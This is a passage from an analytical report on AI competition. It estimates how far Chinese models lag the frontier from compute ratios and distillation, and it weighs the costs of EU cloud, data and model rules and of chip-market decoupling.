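The formula also shows what changes in chip supply are worth. With g at 15, doubling or halving the follower's computing power moves the lag by

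ln(2) / ln(15) ≈ 0.26 years

or about three months. If large sales of Nvidia's H200 had doubled the computing power of China's laboratories, as McGuire feared they might, Chinese models would eventually have come about three months closer to the frontier. If China lost the quarter of its computing power that it may have been renting abroad, R would rise by a third and the lag by 1.3 months. The effect would be larger if the lost chips were the ones that laboratories used for training.

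The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A model's capability depends only on effective compute, so talent and data matter only through efficiency.
- Both sides put the same share of their computing power into their best models.
- Growth is steady over the period of the lag.
- Every improvement in algorithms reaches both sides at once.

The last assumption matters most. It holds fairly well for ideas that laboratories publish, but poorly for ideas they keep secret. If secret methods made the leader twice as efficient as the follower, they would add another three months to the lag.

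### Why the lag is shorter than the chip gap suggests

With g at 15 and R at 16, the ratio that 80,000 Hours gives for the two countries' computing power, the formula predicts a lag of just over 12 months. The same article puts the actual lag at six and a half months. A lag of six months would imply an R of about 4, so Chinese laboratories appear to make up the remaining factor of about four in some other way.

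How each country uses its chips may partly explain why progress in models does not closely track total computing power. The American total includes chips held separately by several laboratories, each developing its own frontier models, and chips that serve hundreds of millions of users. A Chinese laboratory with few customers can devote more of its chips to its next model. Releasing a model's weights also helps, because other companies then run the model on their own hardware. Tencent and others use domestic chips for inference, which frees their Nvidia chips for training.

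The gap in computing power also appears in individual training runs, even when the resulting models are similar. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used about 11 times as many for GPT-5, released almost six months earlier. Their scores on the index, 148 and 150, are not statistically distinguishable. General progress in algorithms over those months would explain a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of nearly 7 unexplained. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true factor could be much smaller or larger.

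Chinese developers have efficient designs. DeepSeek's V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so each token takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would take if the model used them all. But American laboratories can build mixture-of-experts models too, and a technique that both sides use leaves R unchanged.

Copying ideas helps followers more than leaders. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's computing power can make up the difference. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Ho notes that several other laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing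 AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

A follower that sees a rival succeed knows that the method works and can skip many experiments that would have failed. But leaders also learn from followers, and even a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. Ho doubts that copying ideas comes close to making up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

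#### Learning from a rival's outputs

The largest one-sided saving probably comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model, often discards the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to produce answers like those that remain. The weaker model learns from worked examples of a skill that the stronger model's developer had to find through expensive trial and error.

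It takes surprisingly little data. A developer can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI, while DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion. DeepSeek's own results with smaller models show what carries over and what is lost:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
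| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of the mathematics score but loses more than half of the science score. A way of reasoning appears to fit into a small model more easily than a large body of knowledge does.

In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three and favours stricter controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the R1 example needed. He guesses, from patchy evidence across several models, that distillation can reduce the computing power a laboratory needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A reduction of that size would alone account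 for most of the missing factor of four.

Distillation has limits that fit China's results. Distilled models tend to do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on unfamiliar problems. They can also learn only from what the stronger model outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on cyberattacks. This explanation is untested but plausible, because American companies add safeguards to their public models that block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which leaves little to copy.

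#### A faster frontier

The missing factor may also be smaller than it looks, because the formula depends on g as well as R, and different combinations of the two can produce the same lag. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. This suggests that methods have recently been improving much faster than threefold a year. If they improved twelvefold a year, g would be 60, and even an R of 10 would produce a lag of less than seven months.

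DeepSeek's own record supports this. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, scored 133 on the index. V3.2, released a year later, scored 146 with only about 27 per cent more total training computation, a gain equal to nearly a full year of frontier progress. Some of the computing burden shifted from training to use, because V3.2 reasons at length and so needs more computing power for every answer.

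### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient

Many people think DeepSeek's success proves that the chip controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become inventive, and this is partly true. To cope with the H800's deliberately slow links, DeepSeek's engineers programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip only to manage communication. They timed that communication to overlap with arithmetic, so the slow links caused little delay. A laboratory with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do such tedious work.

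But this invention mostly offset a disadvantage. It tied up about 15 per cent of each chip's processing units, and DeepSeek asked chip designers to build hardware to do this work instead.

Other DeepSeek methods are useful to all developers. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of the conversation. In DeepSeek's V2, it cut the memory needed for that record by 93 per cent compared with the company's earlier model. Group relative policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. The model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how each compares with the group's average, so developers don't have to train a second model to judge the answers.

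Ho accepts that scarcity can encourage this sort of work. A small laboratory may try a risky idea that could save a lot of computing power, while a large one has more to lose because it would stake a far more expensive training run on the same idea. He still expects the better-supplied laboratories to innovate at least as fast. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes many chips, and laboratories spend most of their computing power on such experiments. The richer companies also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google or OpenAI developed the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), the laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models.

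DeepSeek has described its shortage of computing power as a handicap. In a 2024 interview its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their architectures, training methods and data were weaker. If he was right, nearly two years of chip controls had not yet made Chinese laboratories more efficient than their rivals. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models, attributed this to less training computation, and promised to use more in future. Liang had a motive to complain about controls that hurt his business, but in the V3.2 report the company was admitting a weakness in its own product.

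Even when a shortage of computing power leads to a good idea, the other side usually adopts it too. Suppose DeepSeek finds a way to get twice as much from each chip. While only DeepSeek uses it, R halves and the lag falls by about three months. Once American laboratories adopt it, R and the lag return to their previous values. This can happen quickly, because DeepSeek publishes most of its methods. Some improvements also favour the side with more computing power. Ho gives the example of the Transformer, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

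Scarcity may therefore speed up AI progress in general by producing useful ideas that everyone can adopt, but it does little to help the side with fewer chips catch up. The exception would be an idea that helps only on weak hardware, such as DeepSeek's communication trick, because the better-supplied side has no use for it, though such an idea can only reduce the disadvantage and cannot produce a lead.

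### What could widen the lag

Chinese laboratories developed the models measured up to the autumn of 2026 while they could still rent Nvidia's newest chips abroad and use American models fairly freely. Both have since become harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported a forecast on 27 November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, China's still-maturing chips and software, and an American crackdown on distillation. Evaluators measured lags of nine months or more for some earlier models, but the longest they reported for a model released in 2026 was CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro. In the simple model, the lag would grow from six months to nine if China's effective compute halved relative to America's. Losing rented capacity alone would not cause that large a drop, but also losing part of the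 benefit of distillation could.

Tang Jie of Zhipu, a developer well placed to know, said before Ho's essay appeared in April that the gap might be widening. Ho thought it had been fairly stable, because the difference in total computing power had not grown much. He thought it unlikely to narrow over the next two or three years, and saw reasons it could grow as American companies complete data centres with millions of chips.

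Computing power may also matter more now because a growing share of progress in models comes from reinforcement learning. Ho notes that distillation cannot fully replace this, so Chinese laboratories need to build their own practice environments and run the training themselves. But Huawei's chips suit reinforcement learning better than pre-training, so the laboratories are at less of a disadvantage in it.

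Capability also depends increasingly on how much computing power a user applies to each problem. In the simulated network attack, UK AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A single user may therefore be able to afford more attempts with Chinese models. However, a country short of chips cannot run millions of such attempts at once, and benchmarks that test one model on one problem at a time do not measure that limit.

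Automated research could be the most important of these changes. A laboratory can already use its best model to write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. In April 2026, Ho thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. The leader would then have both a better model to do the research and more chips to run copies of it. Its algorithms would improve faster, so the capability gap could widen even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

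This violates the formula's assumption that improvements reach both sides. Suppose R is 10 and both sides' computing power grows fivefold in a year, but the leader's methods improve threefold and the follower's only twofold. R then rises to 15 and the lag to 12 months. If the follower's computing power also grows only threefold, R reaches 25 and the lag is a little over 14 months. A follower can limit the increase by copying, but it has less to copy if the leader uses its best model mainly for internal research.

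Automated research would also make each month of lag represent more progress. If it doubled g from 15 to 30 while R stayed at 10, the lag would eventually fall from 10 months to 8. The follower would appear to be catching up even though it still had a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

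## What separate clouds, data rules and model rules cost

European developers can buy any Nvidia chip they can afford, so they do not face the shortage that holds back Chinese laboratories. Instead, rules on clouds, data and models separate Europe from the American stack, though some are only proposed. These rules raise costs and delay products, mostly for the people and organisations that use AI. Their effect on the companies that build frontier models is smaller and harder to trace.

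### Two estimates for a European cloud

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would bar most foreign-controlled providers from roughly a tenth of public-sector cloud uses. The European Commission estimates that the act would cost up to €18 billion. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, puts the cost at €115 billion for 2027 to 2036. The trade body CCIA Europe funded the ECIPE study, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. CCIA Europe's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which stand to lose business under the bill.

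Both estimates are mainly the cost of porting, which means moving an application from one cloud to another. An application on Amazon's cloud often also uses Amazon's database and login system. Programmers have to find an equivalent for each on the new cloud, change the code, copy the data and test everything. They then run the old and new versions side by side until they trust the new one. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) assumes that this takes 408 hours for a small application (about €31,000 at the Commission's rate of €75 an hour), 3,337 hours for a medium-sized one (about €250,000) and 8,000 hours for a large one, such as a healthcare system (€600,000).

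The Commission assumes that 6,400 public bodies have 1,200 IT services each. About 30 per cent of these services already run in a cloud, and 30 per cent of those would need level 2 or higher in the bill's four-level scheme:

6,400 × 1,200 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 691,000 applications

Porting them all would cost €86.3 billion, at an average of about €125,000 each. The Commission treats this as a maximum, because public bodies would not all move at once and would change providers for some applications anyway when contracts end. In its more plausible case, it counts the uses that need level 4 and about half of those that need level 3, spread over three years. That comes to €14.8 billion, or €2.5 billion if only the level 4 uses move. Porting therefore appears to make up most of the €18 billion.

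The inputs are uncertain. The number of services per body comes from discussions with three groups that represent about 200 authorities. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality board, rejected two drafts of the assessment. It rejected the second, in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), partly because the draft did not adequately count transition costs and seemed to overestimate the benefits. It accepted a third draft in May 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* gives a lower range for porting, €620 million to €4 billion, but this appears to belong to a voluntary version of the scheme that the Commission did not choose.

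The Greek trade publication Infocom gives the breakdown of ECIPE's central figure:

| Component | Cost, 2027 to 2036 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Moving applications and rewriting software | €79.1 billion | 69% |
| Dearer cloud service | €34 billion | 30% |
| Delayed benefits from digital projects | €1.9 billion | 2% |

ECIPE's total of €115 billion depends on two assumptions. The first is that 20 per cent of the affected workloads will need one of the top two levels, twice the share the Commission expects. The second is that the rules will reach a quarter of private cloud use in critical sectors such as banking, energy and health. Article 31 of the bill allows this extension but does not require it, and it accounts for about €80 billion of the total. With narrow application, the total falls to €35.6 billion, and with broad application it rises to €233 billion. According to the French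 article *Les Big Tech américains avertissent l'Europe*, ECIPE presents none of the three scenarios as a forecast.

Public budgets would bear €33.3 billion of ECIPE's central figure. If costs rise in proportion to the number of workloads moved, using the Commission's share of 10 per cent instead of ECIPE's 20 would reduce this to about €17 billion, close to the Commission's upper estimate. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and items, but it suggests that their estimates differ more because of the number of workloads that would have to move than because of the cost of moving each one.

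The Commission's hours include changes to code, so CCIA Europe goes too far when it also complains that the Commission ignored the cost of rewriting software. But the Commission modelled only applications that run on basic rented virtual machines, and left out those built on a provider's more specialised tools, which are often harder to move. It also left out the possible savings from AI coding tools. Labour makes up nearly all of the porting cost, so tools that halved the hours would nearly halve that cost.

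Even ECIPE estimates that the effect on the whole economy would be small. In a separate calculation, it estimates that the bill would lower the EU's output by 0.046 per cent, or about €8.5 billion. Smaller countries might pay more than their share, because most of the providers that could meet the top levels are in France and Germany.

### The price of staying dependent

ECIPE puts no value on security or resilience, so its study cannot show whether the bill is worth its cost. One way to judge is to treat a separate stack as insurance against a serious cut-off by an American provider or government. Spread over ten years, €115 billion is €11.5 billion a year. If the chance of a cut-off is 1 per cent a year, that expense is worthwhile only if a cut-off would do more than €1.15 trillion of damage, about 6 per cent of the EU's annual output. At the Commission's €18 billion, the break-even damage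 is €180 billion, or about 1 per cent. Both break-even figures assume that a European cloud would prevent all of the damage. They also ignore any protection after 2036, and including it would strengthen the case for the bill.

Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe* quotes a reply from Jurgita Misevičiūtė of Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email and storage. She says that European businesses and governments already send well over €11.5 billion a year to American cloud companies, and that this money subsidises the competition. Customers get cloud services in return, so the cost of dependence is only what Europeans overpay or risk, such as higher prices when a customer cannot easily leave. *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that American companies dominate every major layer of software,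 so few customers could leave quickly.

Other critics expect the bill to do too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report for the policy group Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build a European stack. The 70 per cent of public activities at level 1 would escape the bill's full risk assessment, and the Commission could later open level 3 to providers from approved countries. Irion and Warso also object that the bill leaves room for American companies at level 2 and has no rule on hardware. If they are right, the bill will cost little because it will change little, which fits the Commission's narrow scenario better than ECIPE's central one.

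The main difficulty for AI is that European clouds offer limited AI services. The European Commission compared three of them, IONOS, OVHcloud and STACKIT, with the three largest American clouds. The European clouds match the American ones on virtual machines, storage and databases, which cover most of what public bodies use. They only partly match them on platforms for training AI models and on managed inference, where the provider runs a model for the customer. A tax office could therefore move its database more easily than its AI assistant. At the top levels, it would also need a model that a European operator can run itself. In practice, its options are a Mistral model, an open-weight model, or a closed American model whose developer agrees to license it to the operator.

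The bill could also increase Europe's computing power. Its goals include at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity by 2035, with expected investment of €300 billion by 2036 (Belfer Center, 2026). If faster permits and public funding achieve even part of this, European AI developers could gain more from the extra capacity than they lose from the rules on public purchasing.

### What happens when data cannot move

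A company that must keep data in one country cannot process it on idle machines elsewhere, so it needs more spare capacity for busy periods. If n countries have similar demand that rises and falls independently, separate data centres need √n times as much spare capacity as one shared pool, so four countries would need twice as much.

Location rules can also leave developers with less training data. In a 2022 study, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the part of a language model's error caused by limited data is proportional to

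D^(−0.28)

where D is the number of tokens in the training data. Halving the data raises that part of the error by about 21 per cent, and the total error by less. A loss of variety can do more harm. A program that learned to read scans in one country's hospitals may make mistakes with the patients and machines of another. Developers can partly avoid this with federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends out only changes to the model's weights. But every site then needs suitable chips, and engineers have to coordinate them.

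Rules from two blocs can together keep a company from training on its own data, as happened to Tesla in China. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company take driving video out of the country and that the American government would not let it train its system there. Tesla instead used internet videos of Chinese streets and a simulator. The project continued, but with poorer material than the video Tesla's own cars had already recorded.

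The OECD and the WTO modelled the wider cost in their 2025 study *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*. If every country fully restricted data flows, world output would fall by about 4.5 per cent and exports by 8.5 per cent. If data moved freely within geopolitical blocs but not between them, output would fall by a little over 1 per cent. Abolishing all the rules would also reduce output, by almost 1 per cent, because people and companies would trust foreign services less. The best result, a gain of about 1.8 per cent, came from open flows with safeguards. The model estimates how rules affect trade and trust across the economy, so it provides little evidence about the quality of AI models.

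The evidence on how companies respond to data protection law is more direct. Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. Under the law, the European companies stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than the comparison predicted. The researchers estimate that the GDPR acted like a 20 per cent increase in the cost of data. They also found that companies could not easily substitute computing for data, which explains why both fell.

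The study does not show that Europe built worse AI as a result. Its records mostly predate the boom in generative AI, and some of the missing data was probably information that companies had no good reason to keep, which the law was meant to reduce. The GDPR is a privacy law, and a strict rule on where data must be stored could have different effects. Still, a European bank or retailer that holds less data has less to use when adapting a model to its own customers.

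#### How much of this reaches frontier training

Developers train frontier models mainly on web pages, books, code and synthetic data, which other models generate. Location rules hardly affect these sources, because a developer can collect public web pages from anywhere. But the GDPR does apply to personal information on public pages. In June 2024, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, Meta postponed its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta began the training in May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it. The dispute delayed Meta's use of one source by about a year, while the company continued to train its models on others.

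Copyright law could matter more. EU law currently lets developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder objects, and the Commission is considering changes. CCIA Europe's *Rewriting EU AI and Copyright Rules Puts €600 Billion at Risk* (2026) promotes a study's claim that restricting this freedom could cost the EU up to €600 billion a year. That is about 3 per cent of the EU's output and 70 times the annual loss that ECIPE attributes to the cloud bill. The figure should be treated with caution because of its source and its size. Still, developers might not escape new limits by training abroad, because the AI Act already requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with European copyright law.

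Private data may also become more important. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up all public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic data has eased this shortage, especially in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Developers also learn from how people use their products, and separate markets divide that information. For example, ByteDance sees how Chinese office workers use a chatbot, while OpenAI sees this for American ones. Nobody appears to have measured what either company loses by not seeing how the other's users behave.

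### Products that arrive late or not at all

American companies have released several well-known AI products in the EU months after their first release elsewhere.

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay | Main rule in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None specified |
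| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months | None specified |

The median delay in this group is five months, nearly as long as the usual lag between American and Chinese models. But these are conspicuous cases, not a fair sample of all releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 to European and American customers at the same time, and businesses could often use a model through its API before the consumer product arrived.

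Regulation only partly explains the delays. Companies often release a product in stages to limit demand, and Bard also reached Canada later than the EU. Regulation's influence is clearest in Apple's case. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. It offered the same features on Macs in the EU from the start, because the law's duties covered the iPhone but not the Mac. The law evidently influenced Apple's decision, although the company was also campaigning against it and had an interest in making the delay visible.

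Meta went further and withheld models from European developers, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its licences for the versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 that can interpret images exclude companies and individuals based in the EU. Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained the models, but a start-up in Berlin could not legally build on the weights. Chinese developers offered similar models without that restriction.

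American laboratories keep their best models from China more deliberately. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Chinese developers including Zhipu and Baidu offered its customers free tokens and help with switching, so the immediate effect was to send customers to Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's accusations of distillation also suggest that the blocks can be evaded. The blocks are probably better at keeping Chinese companies from building products on American models than at stopping Chinese laboratories from learning from those models.

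### If the largest Chinese weights stop appearing

China's export registration has been compulsory since October 2026, but it has had little visible effect on open-weight releases. SenseTime released a small model in November, and DeepSeek published its code for serving V4.1 Flash on 1 December. Neither release is a good test of the rules, because the draft licences are aimed at the largest and most capable models. No laboratory appears to have publicly blamed the registration for holding back a model, but one that was affected might prefer not to criticise the ministry that handles its application.

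If China did restrict its largest models, foreign developers would keep the weights they had already downloaded but lose access to later versions. If the best open model were six months behind the frontier when releases stopped, that same model would be 18 months behind a year later. American and European open-weight models would fill part of the gap, and how much users lost would depend on how good those models were by then.

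Few organisations run the largest models themselves. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, more than the combined memory of the eight Nvidia B200 chips in a standard server. Most users rent the model from a hosting company. Because anyone may host open weights, many companies sell access to the same model and compete on price. If the weights were closed, only the Chinese developer and its partners could sell access, and they could charge more.

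Some users need a model's weights for reasons other than price. A hospital may want to adapt a model to patient records that it cannot send to China. Researchers examine weights to learn how a model produces its answers. Government evaluators run the weights themselves to keep their test questions secret. If Chinese models were available only through an API, they would have to send those questions to the company they were evaluating. European public bodies might also have to choose between American models that their cloud rules discourage and a smaller selection of European ones.

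Commercial users already depend on these models to some extent. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb could switch to another model, but would have to test it and perhaps pay more. Chinese laboratories would lose too, because users who now rely on foreign hosts would move to the laboratories' own services and compete for their scarce accelerators. This gives Beijing a reason to keep the automatic licences it has promised.

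### Who bears the cost

Most of the expense and delay falls on organisations that want to use AI. In ECIPE's central scenario, public bodies and companies spend billions on moving software, but little of that money would otherwise have paid for frontier training. When a product is delayed, Europeans use an older assistant for a few months while the developer works on the next model. European developers face some extra work, but ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, considers other obstacles more important. It argues that Europe "cannot procure or certify its way to frontier capability" and needs more computing capacity, better access to the electricity grid and deeper capital markets.

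Slower adoption could still affect frontier development indirectly, since customers supply revenue and examples of how people use models. Data rules would have a more direct effect if progress came to depend on information that is not on the public web. Medical AI and self-driving cars already depend on such information, because hospital records and road video are hard to replace. A language model can learn to program from public code and automatic tests, but medical AI developers who are denied access to real patient records cannot use them to check synthetic ones.

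## Whether a divided market slows or speeds the leading bloc

Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI chip costs $20 billion to design. In a single market of 10 million chips, the design adds $2,000 to the cost of each. If each bloc pays for its own design, a bloc that sells 8 million chips has to recover $2,500 on each, and a bloc that sells 2 million has to recover $10,000. The split makes little difference to the larger bloc, because the extra $500 is just over 1 per cent of the $40,000 price that Epoch AI assumes for an Nvidia B300. The smaller bloc's full design cost of $10,000 per chip is half the assumed price of Huawei's 950DT.

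Factories also get cheaper with practice. A common way to describe this is the learning curve

c(x) = c₁ × x^(−b)

where x is the number of chips a factory has made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first one and b sets how fast the cost falls. If the cost falls by 20 per cent each time total output doubles, b is about 0.32. A bloc with a fifth of the other's experience then pays 5^0.32 ≈ 1.68 times as much per chip, or 68 per cent more. The leader also loses something, because it no longer makes the chips that the other bloc would have bought. With four fifths of the experience it would otherwise have had, it pays about 7 per cent more.

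If chips that cost 7 per cent more left American laboratories with 7 per cent less computing power, they would reach each new level of capability a little later. Assuming again that effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, the delay is

ln(1.07) / ln(15) ≈ 0.025 years

or about nine days. It is also a one-off delay, after which the frontier advances as fast as before.

The 20 per cent rate is realistic. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found it to be the average in a 1994 study of seven generations of memory chips. They also found that companies learned as readily from the output of foreign competitors as from that of domestic ones, and that little experience carried over from one generation to the next. Both findings make a split less harmful than the simple curve suggests. TSMC also keeps learning from the chips it makes for phones and other products, regardless of who buys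 the accelerators.

### What models of the whole economy measure

Economists have made larger estimates, usually of more extreme splits. BCG and SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) estimates that making every region produce all the chips it uses would take at least $1 trillion of extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) estimates that global integration lowers prices by 25 to 40 per cent, which is nearly the same price difference, and saves $45 billion to $125 billion a year in operating costs. SIA, the American chipmakers' association, has an interest in open markets. More importantly, the American bloc is nowhere near this kind of self-sufficiency and does not need it while TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers remain its suppliers.

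Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021) modelled a split in high-technology trade alone in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They raised barriers in two sectors (electronics with machinery, and transport equipment) until almost all trade between the rival countries stopped. Countries in the model lose exports, pay more for imports, move workers and capital into industries where they are less productive, and learn less from foreign research. Using data on patents and research spending from 2000 to 2013, the economists estimated that foreign research had added 0.4 to 0.5 per cent a year to labour productivity in the leading countries. They then removed this benefit between rivals for eight years. The combined losses reach about 5 per cent of output for many economies.

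*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) models learning through imports across all kinds of trade. Góes and Bekkers sorted countries into a Western and an Eastern bloc by their votes at the United Nations, then made trade between the blocs so expensive in the model that it fell by 98 per cent. They set the strength of learning so that the model reproduced actual economic growth between 2004 and 2019.

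| Model | Scenario | Loss to the United States or the West | Loss to China or the East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerdeiro and colleagues, misallocation only | The United States and China stop high-technology trade | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues, misallocation only | The same, and other countries take sides | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues, misallocation only | All OECD countries against China, and others take sides | 0.3% | 3.9% |
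| Góes and Bekkers, all effects | Full split between West and East by 2040 | 1% to 8% | 8% to 12% |

When Góes and Bekkers confined the split to electronic equipment, the losses shrank to between 0.4 and 1.9 per cent. The leading side loses less than the other in every row of the table. Oxford Economics' *Technological decoupling is the real deglobalisation threat* (2022) also predicts that the costs of restricting knowledge will fall mostly on emerging markets such as China and Russia. *International Cooperation in an Age of Technological Competition*, a theoretical article, argues that a leader can even gain from banning exports, because the ban keeps its technology from a challenger that might later take over the world market.

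The two large models differ on how much the leading bloc loses from a reduced flow of ideas. In Góes and Bekkers' model, Western companies have little to learn from less productive Eastern suppliers, so Western innovation continues almost unchanged and nearly all the West's losses come from trade. Cerdeiro and colleagues' IMF paper finds that when only the United States and China separate, the United States loses almost as much as China from the reduced spread of knowledge, even after scaling down China's research spending, which had produced relatively few international patents. AI methods travel through papers, code and people more than through imported goods, so the IMF paper's measure is more relevant to AI, although its data end a decade before DeepSeek was founded.

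These models estimate output or income, not AI progress. They put accelerators in the same sector as other electrical machinery and don't include training runs or algorithms. A country can grow slightly poorer and still spend far more on AI. In an economy of $30 trillion, a loss of 0.7 per cent is about $210 billion a year. Lang and colleagues expect capital spending by the top American technology companies to rise from over $400 billion in 2025 to more than $800 billion in 2026, an increase almost twice as large as that loss. Cerdeiro and colleagues also leave out industrial policy, although governments have responded to the split by subsidising chip factories and research.

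Newer studies have refined the economics more than they have addressed AI. *The economic costs of supply chain decoupling*, a European Central Bank working paper by Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier, adds the short-run costs that arise because wages adjust slowly. For AI, these costs matter most in the first few years after a rule takes effect, before companies that have lost suppliers or customers find new ones.

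### Whether lost Chinese sales starve American research

American chipmakers have long argued that they pay for research out of sales, so a ban on selling to China would slow the next generation of chips. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank that opposes broad controls, puts numbers on this. American companies sold about $77 billion worth of chips of all kinds in China in 2024. The industry spends 17.7 per cent of its revenue on research, so losing all those sales would cut research by

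0.177 × $77 billion ≈ $14 billion

or 24 per cent of the industry's total. In ITIF's mildest case, where the United States blacklists only some Chinese companies, research falls by just over $1 billion.

Even the extreme case would slow AI only slightly. If better chips raise computing power per dollar by 30 per cent a year, and a 24 per cent cut in research slows this improvement by the same proportion, effective compute at the frontier would grow about 14-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Models would then improve about 2 per cent more slowly. Unlike the nine-day delay, this delay would grow over time, reaching about two and a half months after ten years.

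*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, provides better evidence that controls hurt sellers. It covers 156 American companies that were supplying Chinese customers when the US government put those customers on a trade blacklist. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 per cent more than standard models predicted, costing them a combined $130 billion in market value. Compared with similar companies that also exported to China, the suppliers lost 8.6 per cent of their revenue and cut 6.6 per cent of their jobs. They also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, and three years later they had not made up the loss with customers at home or in allied countries.

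The New York study did not test whether the suppliers cut research. The suppliers did not significantly reduce capital spending, which suggests that managers saw the loss as temporary or protected their long-term plans. The study period also ends around the start of the AI boom, so most of the suppliers were selling into an ordinary market.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compares research spending at 30 leading chip companies over the two years before and after the controls of October 2022. Companies that told investors the controls had affected them raised their spending by 68 per cent, while the others raised it by 27 per cent. The controls did not cause this difference, because they covered the most advanced chips and tools, which were the products most in demand after ChatGPT appeared. But the result shows that strong demand elsewhere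 can more than make up for sales lost to the controls.

Nvidia spent $7.3 billion on research in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $12.9 billion in the year that ended in January 2025, according to its annual accounts. Over the same period, research fell from 27 per cent of its revenue to 10 per cent, because revenue grew much faster. ITIF's assumption of a fixed share therefore poorly describes the company that matters most to AI. Nvidia's sales have also kept growing without China. Global Times reports that the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12 per cent more than in the previous quarter, while assuming no revenue from Chinese data centres.

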